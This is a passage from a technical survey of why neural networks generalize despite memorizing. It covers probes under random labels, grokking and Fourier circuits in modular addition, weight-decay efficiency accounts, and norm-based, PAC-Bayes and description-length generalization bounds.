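A probe built from fully shuffled labels has no information about the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore used the true labels to build the probe after training. The probe classified 95% of test images correctly for the MLP on MNIST and 69% for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, though that network had fit only 83% of its random labels. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, it classified 4% correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. In every network they tested, at least one layer gave better results after training than before.

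In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), Ketha and Ramaswamy followed the probes through training, again mostly with partly shuffled labels. The probe's accuracy was already well above chance before training. It usually rose along with the network's test accuracy, then fell less as the network memorized the wrong labels. In ResNet-18, at the higher levels of shuffling, a probe on some early layers was more accurate before training than the network was at any point during training. Because the probe's decision rule is quadratic, Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried a linear one. It was more accurate than the quadratic probe in many layers, but much less accurate in the early layers of ResNet-18. Replacing the network's final weights with the linear probe's vectors often improved test accuracy immediately.

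These results show that memorization need not destroy information about the true classes. They are weaker evidence that the network has learned those classes, because even an untrained network preserves much of the information in an image, and anyone with the true labels can use that information to tell the classes apart. A lookup table that kept the images as its keys would also preserve this information.

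### Which layers memorize

The early and late layers of a network change in different ways. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 after randomly permuting a fraction of the labels. At each layer, they measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the activations of different classes. They grouped the images with permuted labels once by true class and once by the label used in training.

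At the point of best test accuracy, the true classes became easier to separate from layer to layer, even for images with permuted labels. By the end of training, the last layers had regrouped those images by their wrong labels and mixed up their true classes, while the early layers had hardly changed. When Stephenson and colleagues reset weights in the last few layers to their values from earlier in training, the network generalized again.

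In that experiment, the early layers could have learned about the true classes from the correct labels. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) used fully random labels instead. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a small MLP on top. To probe a layer, they classified each test image by the true classes of the 20 training images with the most similar activations in that layer.

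Without data augmentation, training on random labels reduced probe accuracy, especially in the deeper layers. In the earliest layer probed, accuracy fell from 36.9% before training to 34.3% afterwards. At the output of the ResNet, just before the MLP, it fell from about 40% to 12.4%, not far above chance.

This need not conflict with Ketha and Ramaswamy's 95%, which is for MNIST, where even simple pixel comparisons distinguish the digits well. Also, a nearest-neighbor probe works only if images of the same class lie close together, while the subspace probe can use directions that contribute little to overall distance. On the natural images of CIFAR-100, the subspace probe did poorly too.

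With data augmentation, the result reversed. The network trained on randomly cropped, recolored and flipped copies of the images, as well as on blends of two images, and each copy kept the random label of its original. The network still memorized every random label, but the probe's accuracy at the output of the ResNet was now 76.2%, compared with 91.3% after training with true labels and the same augmentation. The random labels affected only the MLP at the end, where the true classes became hard to recover and the random labels easy. Memorizing took far longer with augmentation. Neither the loss nor the probe's accuracy improved for 3,000 passes, and then both improved quickly.

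Anagnostidis and colleagues explain this by the network's limited capacity. Augmentation produces too many different copies for the network to memorize each one within the available training time. If it learns to ignore the differences between copies of the same image, it has far fewer items to memorize. To test whether the number of copies can exceed what the network can memorize, they gave every copy its own random label and found that, as the number grew, the network eventually could not fit them all. They also measured the distance between copies of an image relative to the distance between different images. This ratio was 0.87 before training, and after training on random labels it was 0.99 without augmentation and 0.68 with it.

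Another control shows that the copies have to resemble each other. For each of 1,000 images, the researchers replaced the copies with 50 other photographs of the same true class and gave them all the original's random label, so 50 different frogs might be labeled "ship". Accuracy was 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 images, because the photographs had too little in common for the network to treat them as one item.

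The 76.2% therefore depends on augmentation as well as random labels, because augmentation gives the network information about which pictures show the same thing. Maennel and colleagues left augmentation out of their experiments for this reason. Still, the study shows that a network can keep its memorized labels in the last few layers while the layers below learn features that work on new images.

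### Networks made of lookup tables

Even a network built from actual lookup tables may generalize to new inputs. In 2018, Satrajit Chatterjee built such networks and tested them on a two-class version of MNIST. Gu and Tresp report that the networks memorized their training examples and still generalized competitively, with little variation from run to run.

This is possible because a table doesn't have to use the whole image as its key. A table that reads only eight black-or-white pixels has 256 entries. The 60,000 training images of MNIST would share these entries, about 234 images to an entry on average, and a new image would usually map to an entry that training images had already filled. Such a table is not a lookup-table solution in the strict sense, since each entry combines information from many examples.

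*Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) uses a mathematical construction to build networks that are guaranteed to fit the training set perfectly. When the networks were built from 500 images of each of two MNIST digits, their accuracy on new images of those digits was almost always above 90%. A method designed only to memorize can therefore generalize when the labels are real and similar images tend to have the same label.

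A lookup table is thus a better description of random labels than of the networks that fit them. No random label helps to predict another, so a network must learn each one from its own example, and the number of weights it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of labels. But the network stores the labels in shared weights, so its scores for some inputs can reveal the labels of others. Its early layers can also learn image features that are useful for other tasks. Its answers on new images depend on its initial weights, whereas a table with a fixed fallback would always give the same answers.

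## Modular addition: a rule that can be read from the weights

The rule for addition modulo a prime number is short and exact, so researchers can check whether a trained network contains it. They can't do this for an image classifier, because nobody can write down the rule that makes a photograph a picture of a cat. Researchers have found the addition rule in the weights of small trained networks. They have also tracked individual networks changing from memorized answers to the rule while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

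### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on larger tables like the earlier one for addition modulo 5. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads a sequence of symbols and uses attention layers to move information between positions. Every number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. The network could learn what a symbol meant only from the equations that contained it.

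The most extreme example was division modulo 97, where the network trained on half of the table. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. The network showed very little generalization to the other half until about step 100,000, and its accuracy there came close to 100% only after nearly a million steps. The loss on that half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall again. Power and colleagues called the late improvement grokking.

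The network took longer to generalize when it had less training data. In a task on permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the table used for training, each 1% reduction in the data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Weight decay helped more than any other setting tested, and more than halved the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. The division run did not use weight decay.

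### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. It fit the training pairs early and generalized after about 10,000 passes through the data. The trained network adds by turning around a circle, as in the second of the three methods described earlier, but uses several circles at once.

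Each circle has a frequency k, a whole number, and one step around it is an angle of w = 2πk/113. The computation goes as follows:

1. The first weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and do the same for b.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine these using two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
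3. For every possible answer c, the last weights compute
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds these cosines over all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Because 113 steps make a whole number of turns, taking the remainder requires no separate step. The cosine in step 3 is therefore exactly 1 when c is the correct remainder, and less than 1 for every other c.

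Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, with one circle and steps of 72 degrees. The number 3 sits at 216 degrees, where the cosine is −0.81 and the sine −0.59. The number 4 sits at 288 degrees, where they are 0.31 and −0.95. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and a sine of (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. These are the coordinates of 144 degrees, the position of the number 2. Step 3 then gives these scores:

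| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 possible answers, one circle scores the right answer only slightly higher than the next best. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

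Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation, because wavy patterns in the weights don't prove that the network relies on them. The intact network's test loss was 0.00000024. Removing the five key frequencies from the hidden layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing everything except the key frequencies from the final scores lowered the loss by 70%. Four more networks with different initial weights used the same method, with three or four frequencies each.

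### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gave the name Clock to the method above and reported that some networks use a different second step, in a method it called the Pizza. These networks take the midpoint between the points for a and b instead of adding their angles. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center of the circle, so the midpoint identifies the sum. But if a and b lie nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the center and the signal is weak. The score of the correct answer therefore depends on the difference between a and b, unlike in a Clock network.

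*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules and tested for that dependence by measuring what fraction of the variation in the correct answer's score remained among pairs with the same difference. The fraction was at least 0.976 in every run. *The Clock and the Pizza* reported 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network, so none of the new networks used the Pizza algorithm.

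Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and compared the shapes these groups form across hundreds of circuits. They found that the architectures that supposedly produce Clocks and Pizzas have equivalent representations.

The companion study *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes the common method as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90, so only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. A prime modulus like 113 has no such factors, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct one. On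 this account, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception and use every available frequency.

This argument is about how networks combine the waves, and at what level of detail two computations count as the same. All sides agree that the trained networks represent numbers with sines and cosines, and the experiments below depend on this.

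### Watching the rule form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies of the finished network, they could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how much of the rule was already there. They defined two quantities:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss after removing from the scores everything except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the rule alone is good enough to give the answers.
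- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can fit these examples without the rule.

Memorized answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them does little damage. Excluded loss therefore stays low while a network relies on memorization and rises when it comes to rely on the rule. The main run went through three phases:

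| Passes | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorization | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually changed how it fit the training examples, but neither the training loss nor the test loss reflected this change. The test loss dropped only during cleanup, when the rule was already in place and the memorized answers were disappearing. Until then, the memorized answers had hidden the rule by adding errors on new pairs. The sudden jump in test accuracy thus came at the end of a gradual process.

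These measures can be computed only after training, because they need the frequencies of the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, says this is typical of such measures and calls grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated them most completely. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss. It would still require knowing that frequencies matter, though not which ones. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

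### What memorizing costs

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay can cause a network to keep changing after it fits every training example. With weight decay, training minimizes the cross-entropy plus α|w|²/2, where |w| is the norm of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Cross-entropy falls as the scores for the correct answers grow, but larger scores usually require larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism inside the network a circuit, and they call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces larger scores from the same weight norm. If the rule is more efficient than the memorized answers, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorized answers. For grokking to occur, the rule must also take longer to learn than the memorized answers.

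The amount of data should decide which solution is more efficient, because each additional example must be memorized but is already covered by the rule. Suppose, as a simplification, that memorizing takes one unit of squared norm per example and the rule requires 1,000 units however many examples there are. The rule then becomes more efficient than memorizing above 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this threshold the critical dataset size. Doubling α doesn't change it, because the squared norm doubles for both solutions.

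To measure the weight norm needed for memorizing alone, the researchers trained networks on completely random labels, which follow no rule. To measure the norm needed for the rule alone, they trained networks on large sets of correctly labeled pairs and kept those in which over 95% of the size of the scores came from the waves of the Fourier algorithm. They varied the weight decay and the number of examples, then compared the norms of networks that gave the correct label the same score. The norm increased with the number of examples for networks trained on random labels but stayed the same for networks that used the rule.

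Zhang and colleagues used random labels in 2016 to show that a network can memorize, whereas Varma and colleagues used them to measure how large the weights must be for it to do so. That measurement may be somewhat too high for correct labels, since a network that memorizes those could store one answer for both 3 + 4 and 4 + 3. It also varied considerably with the initial weights.

The account led to an untested prediction. If a network has learned the rule and then continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorizing them requires smaller weights than the rule does, and the network should go back to memorizing. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued on a small part of them. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy remained at 100%, which they call ungrokking. The second stage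 contained no new examples and no wrong labels, so neither can explain the loss of the rule. As predicted, the fall was sharp and came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay.

Varma and colleagues also looked for networks in which the two solutions were evenly matched. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, long after fitting the training set. But the critical size depended on a network's training history. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. They concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

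### Grokking without shrinking weights

The main weakness of the efficiency account is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as in the original division run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also favors efficient circuits, but more slowly. Weight decay has a large effect in ordinary runs. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested eight strengths of weight decay on a task modulo 97, with ten runs each. No run grokked at 0.001 or 0.01, while every run did between 0.1 and 1, and the time they took fell by a factor of six as weight decay increased from 0.1 to 1. Three runs grokked at 2, and none did at 5.

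*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports experiments that it says refute the idea that weight decay and shrinking weights drive grokking. The researchers trained a teacher network on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked, then trained student networks on 20% of the pairs modulo 107, partly by having them imitate the teacher's output probabilities. The students generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while their weights were growing. Networks trained on the same share of pairs without a teacher did not generalize within 30,000 passes through the data.

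This shows that shrinking weights are not necessary, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary training. A teacher's probabilities can carry information that plain labels lack, as in the experiments of Behrens and Zdeborová, so the students had more information than 20% of the answers. When Singh and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs without a teacher, networks with weight decay grokked, while those without it had not after 15,000 passes.

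*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) tested the role of the norm more directly by repeatedly scaling the weights back to their original size, and the networks still generalized quickly and reliably. The paper concludes that what matters is the effective learning rate, meaning the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Weight decay normally raises this rate by shrinking the weights. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared networks with matched norms and found that a change in their internal representations came before generalization. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), however, argues that the norm does cause the delay in generalization, although it cites a report of grokking on MNIST and film reviews with no weight decay and a rising norm.

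The efficiency account can still hold when the total norm is fixed. A network that moves some of its norm from memorized answers to a more efficient rule gives correct answers higher scores, which lowers its cross-entropy. The experiments are stronger evidence against the narrower claim that the weights have to shrink. Ungrokking and the measurements of how much norm each solution needs still support the idea that the rule needs less norm than memorizing a large dataset. How fast a network switches to the rule seems to depend on several things, including the learning rate.

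### The rule beneath wrong labels

In grokking, the memorized answers eventually disappear. Wrong labels prevent this because the rule can't produce them, so the network has to store them in some other form. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with wrong labels for up to 80% of the training pairs. At 80%, about 1,280 labels were correct and 5,110 were wrong, and the networks fit all of them if they were wide enough. Judged by its output, a network trained on this much noise appeared not to have learned addition.

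Liu and Lu then filtered the weights. Each hidden neuron has 113 weights for the possible values of a, 113 for those of b, and 113 for the possible answers. Each list is a sum of waves. For every neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its answer weights and kept only that frequency in all three lists. The filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. A second network, built from what the filter removed, kept much of the fit to the wrong labels and gave few correct answers on new pairs.

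One might suspect that the filter puts the rule in, since it turns every neuron into a clean wave. The phases of the waves, meaning their starting points, argue against this. Suppose a neuron squares its input. With X = wa + p and Y = wb + q, the square of cos X + cos Y contains the term

2 cos X cos Y = cos(X + Y) + cos(X − Y).

Multiplying this by an answer weight of cos(wc + r) gives, among other terms, half of cos(w(a + b − c) + p + q − r). That wave peaks at the correct answer only if p + q = r. The filter does not change the phases, and Liu and Lu found that the phases approximately satisfied this equation. In networks trained on subtraction, the phases satisfied p − q = r instead. The information about which operation to perform therefore came from training.

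The networks used ReLU, so the derivation applies to them only approximately. But when Liu and Lu replaced ReLU with squaring after training, test accuracy stayed the same or improved, and the networks fit fewer of the wrong labels.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers extracted the phases from networks that had 0.40% accuracy after training on noisy labels. Idealized networks built from these phases reached 95.8%. The same procedure also gave substantial accuracy when applied to networks that had fit their training data but had not yet started to generalize. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there, which agrees with the early rise in excluded loss that Nanda and colleagues saw.

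Waves emerge even when four labels in five are wrong. For training data with some corrupted labels, Wang and colleagues derive the dominant frequencies from the data statistics that control the largest terms of the gradient. Intuitively, the correct labels all push toward the same relation between a, b and the answer, while random wrong labels push in conflicting directions.

Liu and Lu also tried to separate the rule from the memorized labels by dividing up the neurons. They ranked neurons by how closely their answer weights followed a single frequency, or by the largest contribution they could make to the output, and kept the number of top neurons that gave the best validation accuracy. This improved test accuracy, mainly when few labels were wrong, but much less than filtering did. Filtering the selected neurons afterwards still gave lower accuracy than filtering alone. The rule and the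 memorized labels evidently share neurons, so no choice of neurons can fully separate them.

The filter also has limits. Because the neurons are nonlinear, the outputs of the filtered and leftover networks don't add up to the original network's output. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in a transformer's last layer of weights, the share of wrong labels the network reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%, but test accuracy rose only from 76.8% to 87.8%.

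These results make test error a less reliable measure of what a network contains. A high test error means that the network's output doesn't follow the rule on new inputs, but the rule may still be in the weights.

### Tasks without a known formula

Delayed generalization also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*. Varma and colleagues report that it appears in such tasks when the initial weights are very large. Researchers can also partly test the efficiency account without knowing the algorithm. They can shrink the training set and use a test set to check whether a network loses its ability to generalize, and they can measure how the weight norm grows with the number of random labels.

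The result may be less tidy in language models and image classifiers. Modular addition has an efficient solution that networks learn slowly and an inefficient one that they learn quickly, and Varma and colleagues say their explanation depends on there being no solutions in between. Language models learn spelling, grammar, facts and much else at different speeds, and image classifiers can use many partial patterns from the start. Zhang and colleagues also found that image classifiers generalized well without weight decay, so the pressure it puts on networks to keep their weights small can't fully explain generalization there.

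Reading the rule from the weights is even harder to apply to other tasks. The filter works because Liu and Lu knew that the solution consists of waves, and they doubt that general-purpose methods for ranking neurons can replace such knowledge. Even a small change of task can hide the structure. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime found that trained networks used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern was hidden because those studies had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

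Every number from 1 to 4 is a power of 2 modulo 5: 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3. Multiplying these numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents modulo 4. For example, the exponents of 3 and 4 are 3 and 2, which add up to 5, or 1 modulo 4, and 2¹ = 2 is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they found a few clean frequencies in the network's weights, just as for addition. Until then, the network had seemed to have no simple rule, even though it had learned an exact one. Failing to find a rule in an image classifier's weights is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has only memorized its training data.

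## Generalization bounds that depend on the solution found

After the 2016 experiment ruled out useful bounds that depend only on the architecture and the training procedure, theorists turned to bounds that also depend on some property of the trained weights. Such a bound can be small for one trained network and large for another. To be informative, it also has to fall below the error rate of random guessing, which is 90% for ten equally common classes.

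### Margins scaled by the weights

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, built a bound from the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any answers, so the margin has to be compared with how fast the scores can change when the image changes.

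The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two inputs further apart, so the product of the spectral norms limits how far apart the whole network can move two images. If the product is 100, two images 0.05 apart have score vectors at most 5 apart, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most 5√2, or about 7.1. An image with a margin of 10 therefore keeps its label under any change of size 0.05 or less.

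The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, for every γ > 0 and every setting of the weights. It limits the test error to the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, plus a term of order

|X| R ln(W) / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

Here |X|² is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, W is the width of the widest layer (counting the input as a layer), and R is the "spectral complexity". For a ReLU network in its simplest version,

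R = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) × (Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, and bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of its units' weight vectors. Doubling one layer's weights doubles both R and the margins, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio also survives the rescaling of neighboring layers that spoils sharpness.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, using plain SGD and no regularizers. The raw margins at the end of training were similar in the two runs, but the margins divided by R|X|/n were clearly smaller for random labels. Within a single run, the product of the spectral norms kept growing after the generalization gap had leveled off, but dividing the product by the margin canceled this growth.

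The scaled margins for correctly labeled MNIST were far larger than those for CIFAR-10, which fits the fact that digits are easy to classify. With random labels, MNIST looked slightly harder than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 with its true labels looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random ones. The paper points to the high test error on CIFAR-100, but image classifiers normally do much better than chance on it, so a small scaled margin doesn't show that a network has only memorized its labels.

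These comparisons between networks mostly work, but the guarantee itself is much weaker. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that margin bounds of this kind are typically vacuous for networks that interpolate, meaning that the bounds allow a test error of 100%.

### PAC-Bayes bounds on true and noisy labels

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained what they believed were the first informative bounds for trained networks with many more weights than training examples. They had first applied the best available Rademacher bounds for ReLU networks to solutions found by SGD, but those bounds were vacuous.

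Their bounds come from the PAC-Bayes framework, which Neyshabur and colleagues also used. It applies to a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q. Before seeing the data, one fixes another distribution P, the prior. The expected gap between test and training error is then at most of the order of

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2n)),

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. A solution is cheap if its weights can vary a good deal without harming the fit. Take one weight, with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training needs it to be 0.5, give or take 0.5, the divergence is 0.44, or 0.6 bits. If it has to be 0.5 to within 0.01, the divergence is 4.2, or 6.1 bits. (Both distributions here are Gaussian.)

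Dziugaite and Roy optimized the bound itself by searching for a distribution Q that fit the data and stayed close to the prior. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports that on MNIST the bounds were informative for networks trained on the structured data and vacuous for networks trained on noisy data, a distinction the 2016 experiment had shown was needed.

The guarantee covers a network that has been optimized further and has noise in its weights. Extending it to the network that ordinary SGD produced turned out to be hard.

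### Where uniform convergence fails

Most generalization bounds rest on uniform convergence, which means that, for nearly every training set, training error is close to test error for all functions in a chosen class at once. The newer bounds used norms to restrict this class to some of the functions a network can compute. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that even the smallest possible class may not be small enough to explain generalization.

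They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With m training images, the test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, while the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and a related group grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Doubling the data cut the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by about 60%. The bounds divide by √m, but the product of the spectral norms in them grew in proportion to m. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. A blog post from Locus Lab, the research group behind the paper, adds that the bounds were still rising when the dataset was 16 times the size of MNIST.

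To find out whether better norms could help, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a task they could solve on paper. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector with |u|² = 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. The noise has D coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each training example. Its weights on the signal are then 2mu, and its weights on the noise are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

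The classifier has learned the signal and also memorized the noise. If D is 1,024 times m, its score, which should have the same sign as y, is made up as follows:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4y | 0, give or take 1 | right |
| Training example | 4y | 32y, give or take 1 | right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4y | −32y, give or take 1 | wrong |

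The classifier gets about one in 32,000 new examples wrong. But if we reverse the noise in every training example and leave the signals and labels unchanged, it gets all of the altered examples wrong.

Noise of this kind is symmetric around zero, so the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share δ of possible datasets, but even if it excludes 5%, at least 90% of datasets are still included along with their reversed versions. The bound must then hold for a classifier trained on one of these datasets and evaluated on the reversed version, where its error is 100% although its test error is almost zero. So the bound must be close to 1, even though the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent produces, all of which generalize almost perfectly.

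Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained on up to about 65,000 points in 1,000 dimensions. One class lay on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. The test error fell as they added data. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of these points because its boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest point of the other class, although the training objective did not require this.

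They conjecture that SGD in general finds functions that are simple on a large scale and complicated close to the training points. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe a similar split in methods simple enough to analyze, mostly linear regression. In these methods, the fitted function is the sum of a simple part that makes the predictions and a spiky part that fits the noise in the training data. Under the right conditions, the spiky part does little harm to predictions elsewhere.

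Oddly, the error on the reversed dataset is higher than the test error, the opposite of overfitting. Locus Lab concedes that the argument wouldn't apply to a bound that only limited how far the test error can exceed the training error, but existing techniques also limit the gap in the other direction. Nagarajan and Kolter show that this holds even for PAC-Bayes bounds, which people usually state in one direction only. Their result doesn't rule out bounds based on the stability of the training algorithm, or uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularization.

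One could also set the noise weights to zero. The remaining classifier has few parameters, a small bound and a low test error, but it's different from the original classifier. Bounds on noisy or compressed networks may work the same way, by removing the complicated part. They don't explain why the original network does well.

### A bound in bits

The countable-hypothesis bound, which goes back to the 1980s, is easier to work with than any of these. Before seeing the data, give every possible classifier h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every h then satisfies

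test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a single classifier chosen in advance, the chance that the test error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Each classifier h gets its own t, set so that this bound equals P(h)δ. The chance that at least one classifier exceeds its limit is then at most the sum of these bounds, which is δ. Solving exp(−2nt²) = P(h)δ for t gives the square root above.

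A code for writing down classifiers supplies the weights. If h takes C bits, Wilson replaces ln(1/P(h)) with C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the small second term pays for marking where the description ends. For 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the results are:

| Length of the description | Limit on test error minus training error |
|---|---|
| 500 bits | 0.06 |
| 5,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 50,000 bits | 0.59 |
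| 166,000 bits | 1.07 |

The last row gives the number of bits needed to store random labels. Each label has ten equally likely values, so it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and all 50,000 labels take 166,096 bits. A network that stores them gets a limit of 1.07, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

A cleverer code would not make the description much shorter. There are fewer than 2ᵏ descriptions shorter than k bits, and each produces one of about 2^166,096 possible labelings of the training images. The chance that a description more than 100 bits shorter than 166,096 fits random labels perfectly is therefore below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A network that fits random labels must contain about as much information as the labels, however it stores them.

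With true labels, a short description of the network may exist, but one has to find it. Writing out the 1.2 million weights of the smallest network in the 2016 experiment at 32 bits each gives a limit on the test error of about 16, or 1,600%. For the limit to be lower than the error rate of guessing, a network with no training errors has to be described in under about 117,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight. This is possible if the weights are far from independent, for example if they lie in a subspace with few dimensions. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the test error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence. In the formula above, a limit that low requires a description of under 4,000 bits.

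The bound becomes much looser when some of the training labels are wrong. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong, with the mislabeled images chosen at random and each given one of the nine wrong classes at random. Recording which labels are wrong, and what they are, takes about 39,000 bits. For a network that fits every label, the bound is then at least 0.52, even if the rule for the correct labels takes no bits to describe.

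### Wilson's case that nothing needed rethinking

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds, Wilson observes, distinguish real from randomized data, while VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had found a precise formal sense in which enormous neural networks are simple. Wilson proposes Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the trained network. Nobody can compute it in general, but the size of a compressed file of the network puts an upper limit on it.

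The argument relies on what Wilson calls soft inductive biases. A learner can keep every function but prefer some to others, so that it uses complicated functions only when the data require them. The traditional way to avoid overfitting is instead to restrict the class of functions.

Wilson illustrates this by fitting the polynomial w₀ + w₁x + … + w₁₅₀x¹⁵⁰ to a set of points, with a penalty of 2ʲwⱼ² on the j-th coefficient. The penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on x, 1,024 on x¹⁰ and over a million on x²⁰. The polynomial fits data from smooth functions such as x + cos(πx) reasonably well, and it fits pure noise perfectly. In a separate comparison with between 10 and 100 training points, a 15th-order polynomial with graded penalties did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial on data from each of three functions.

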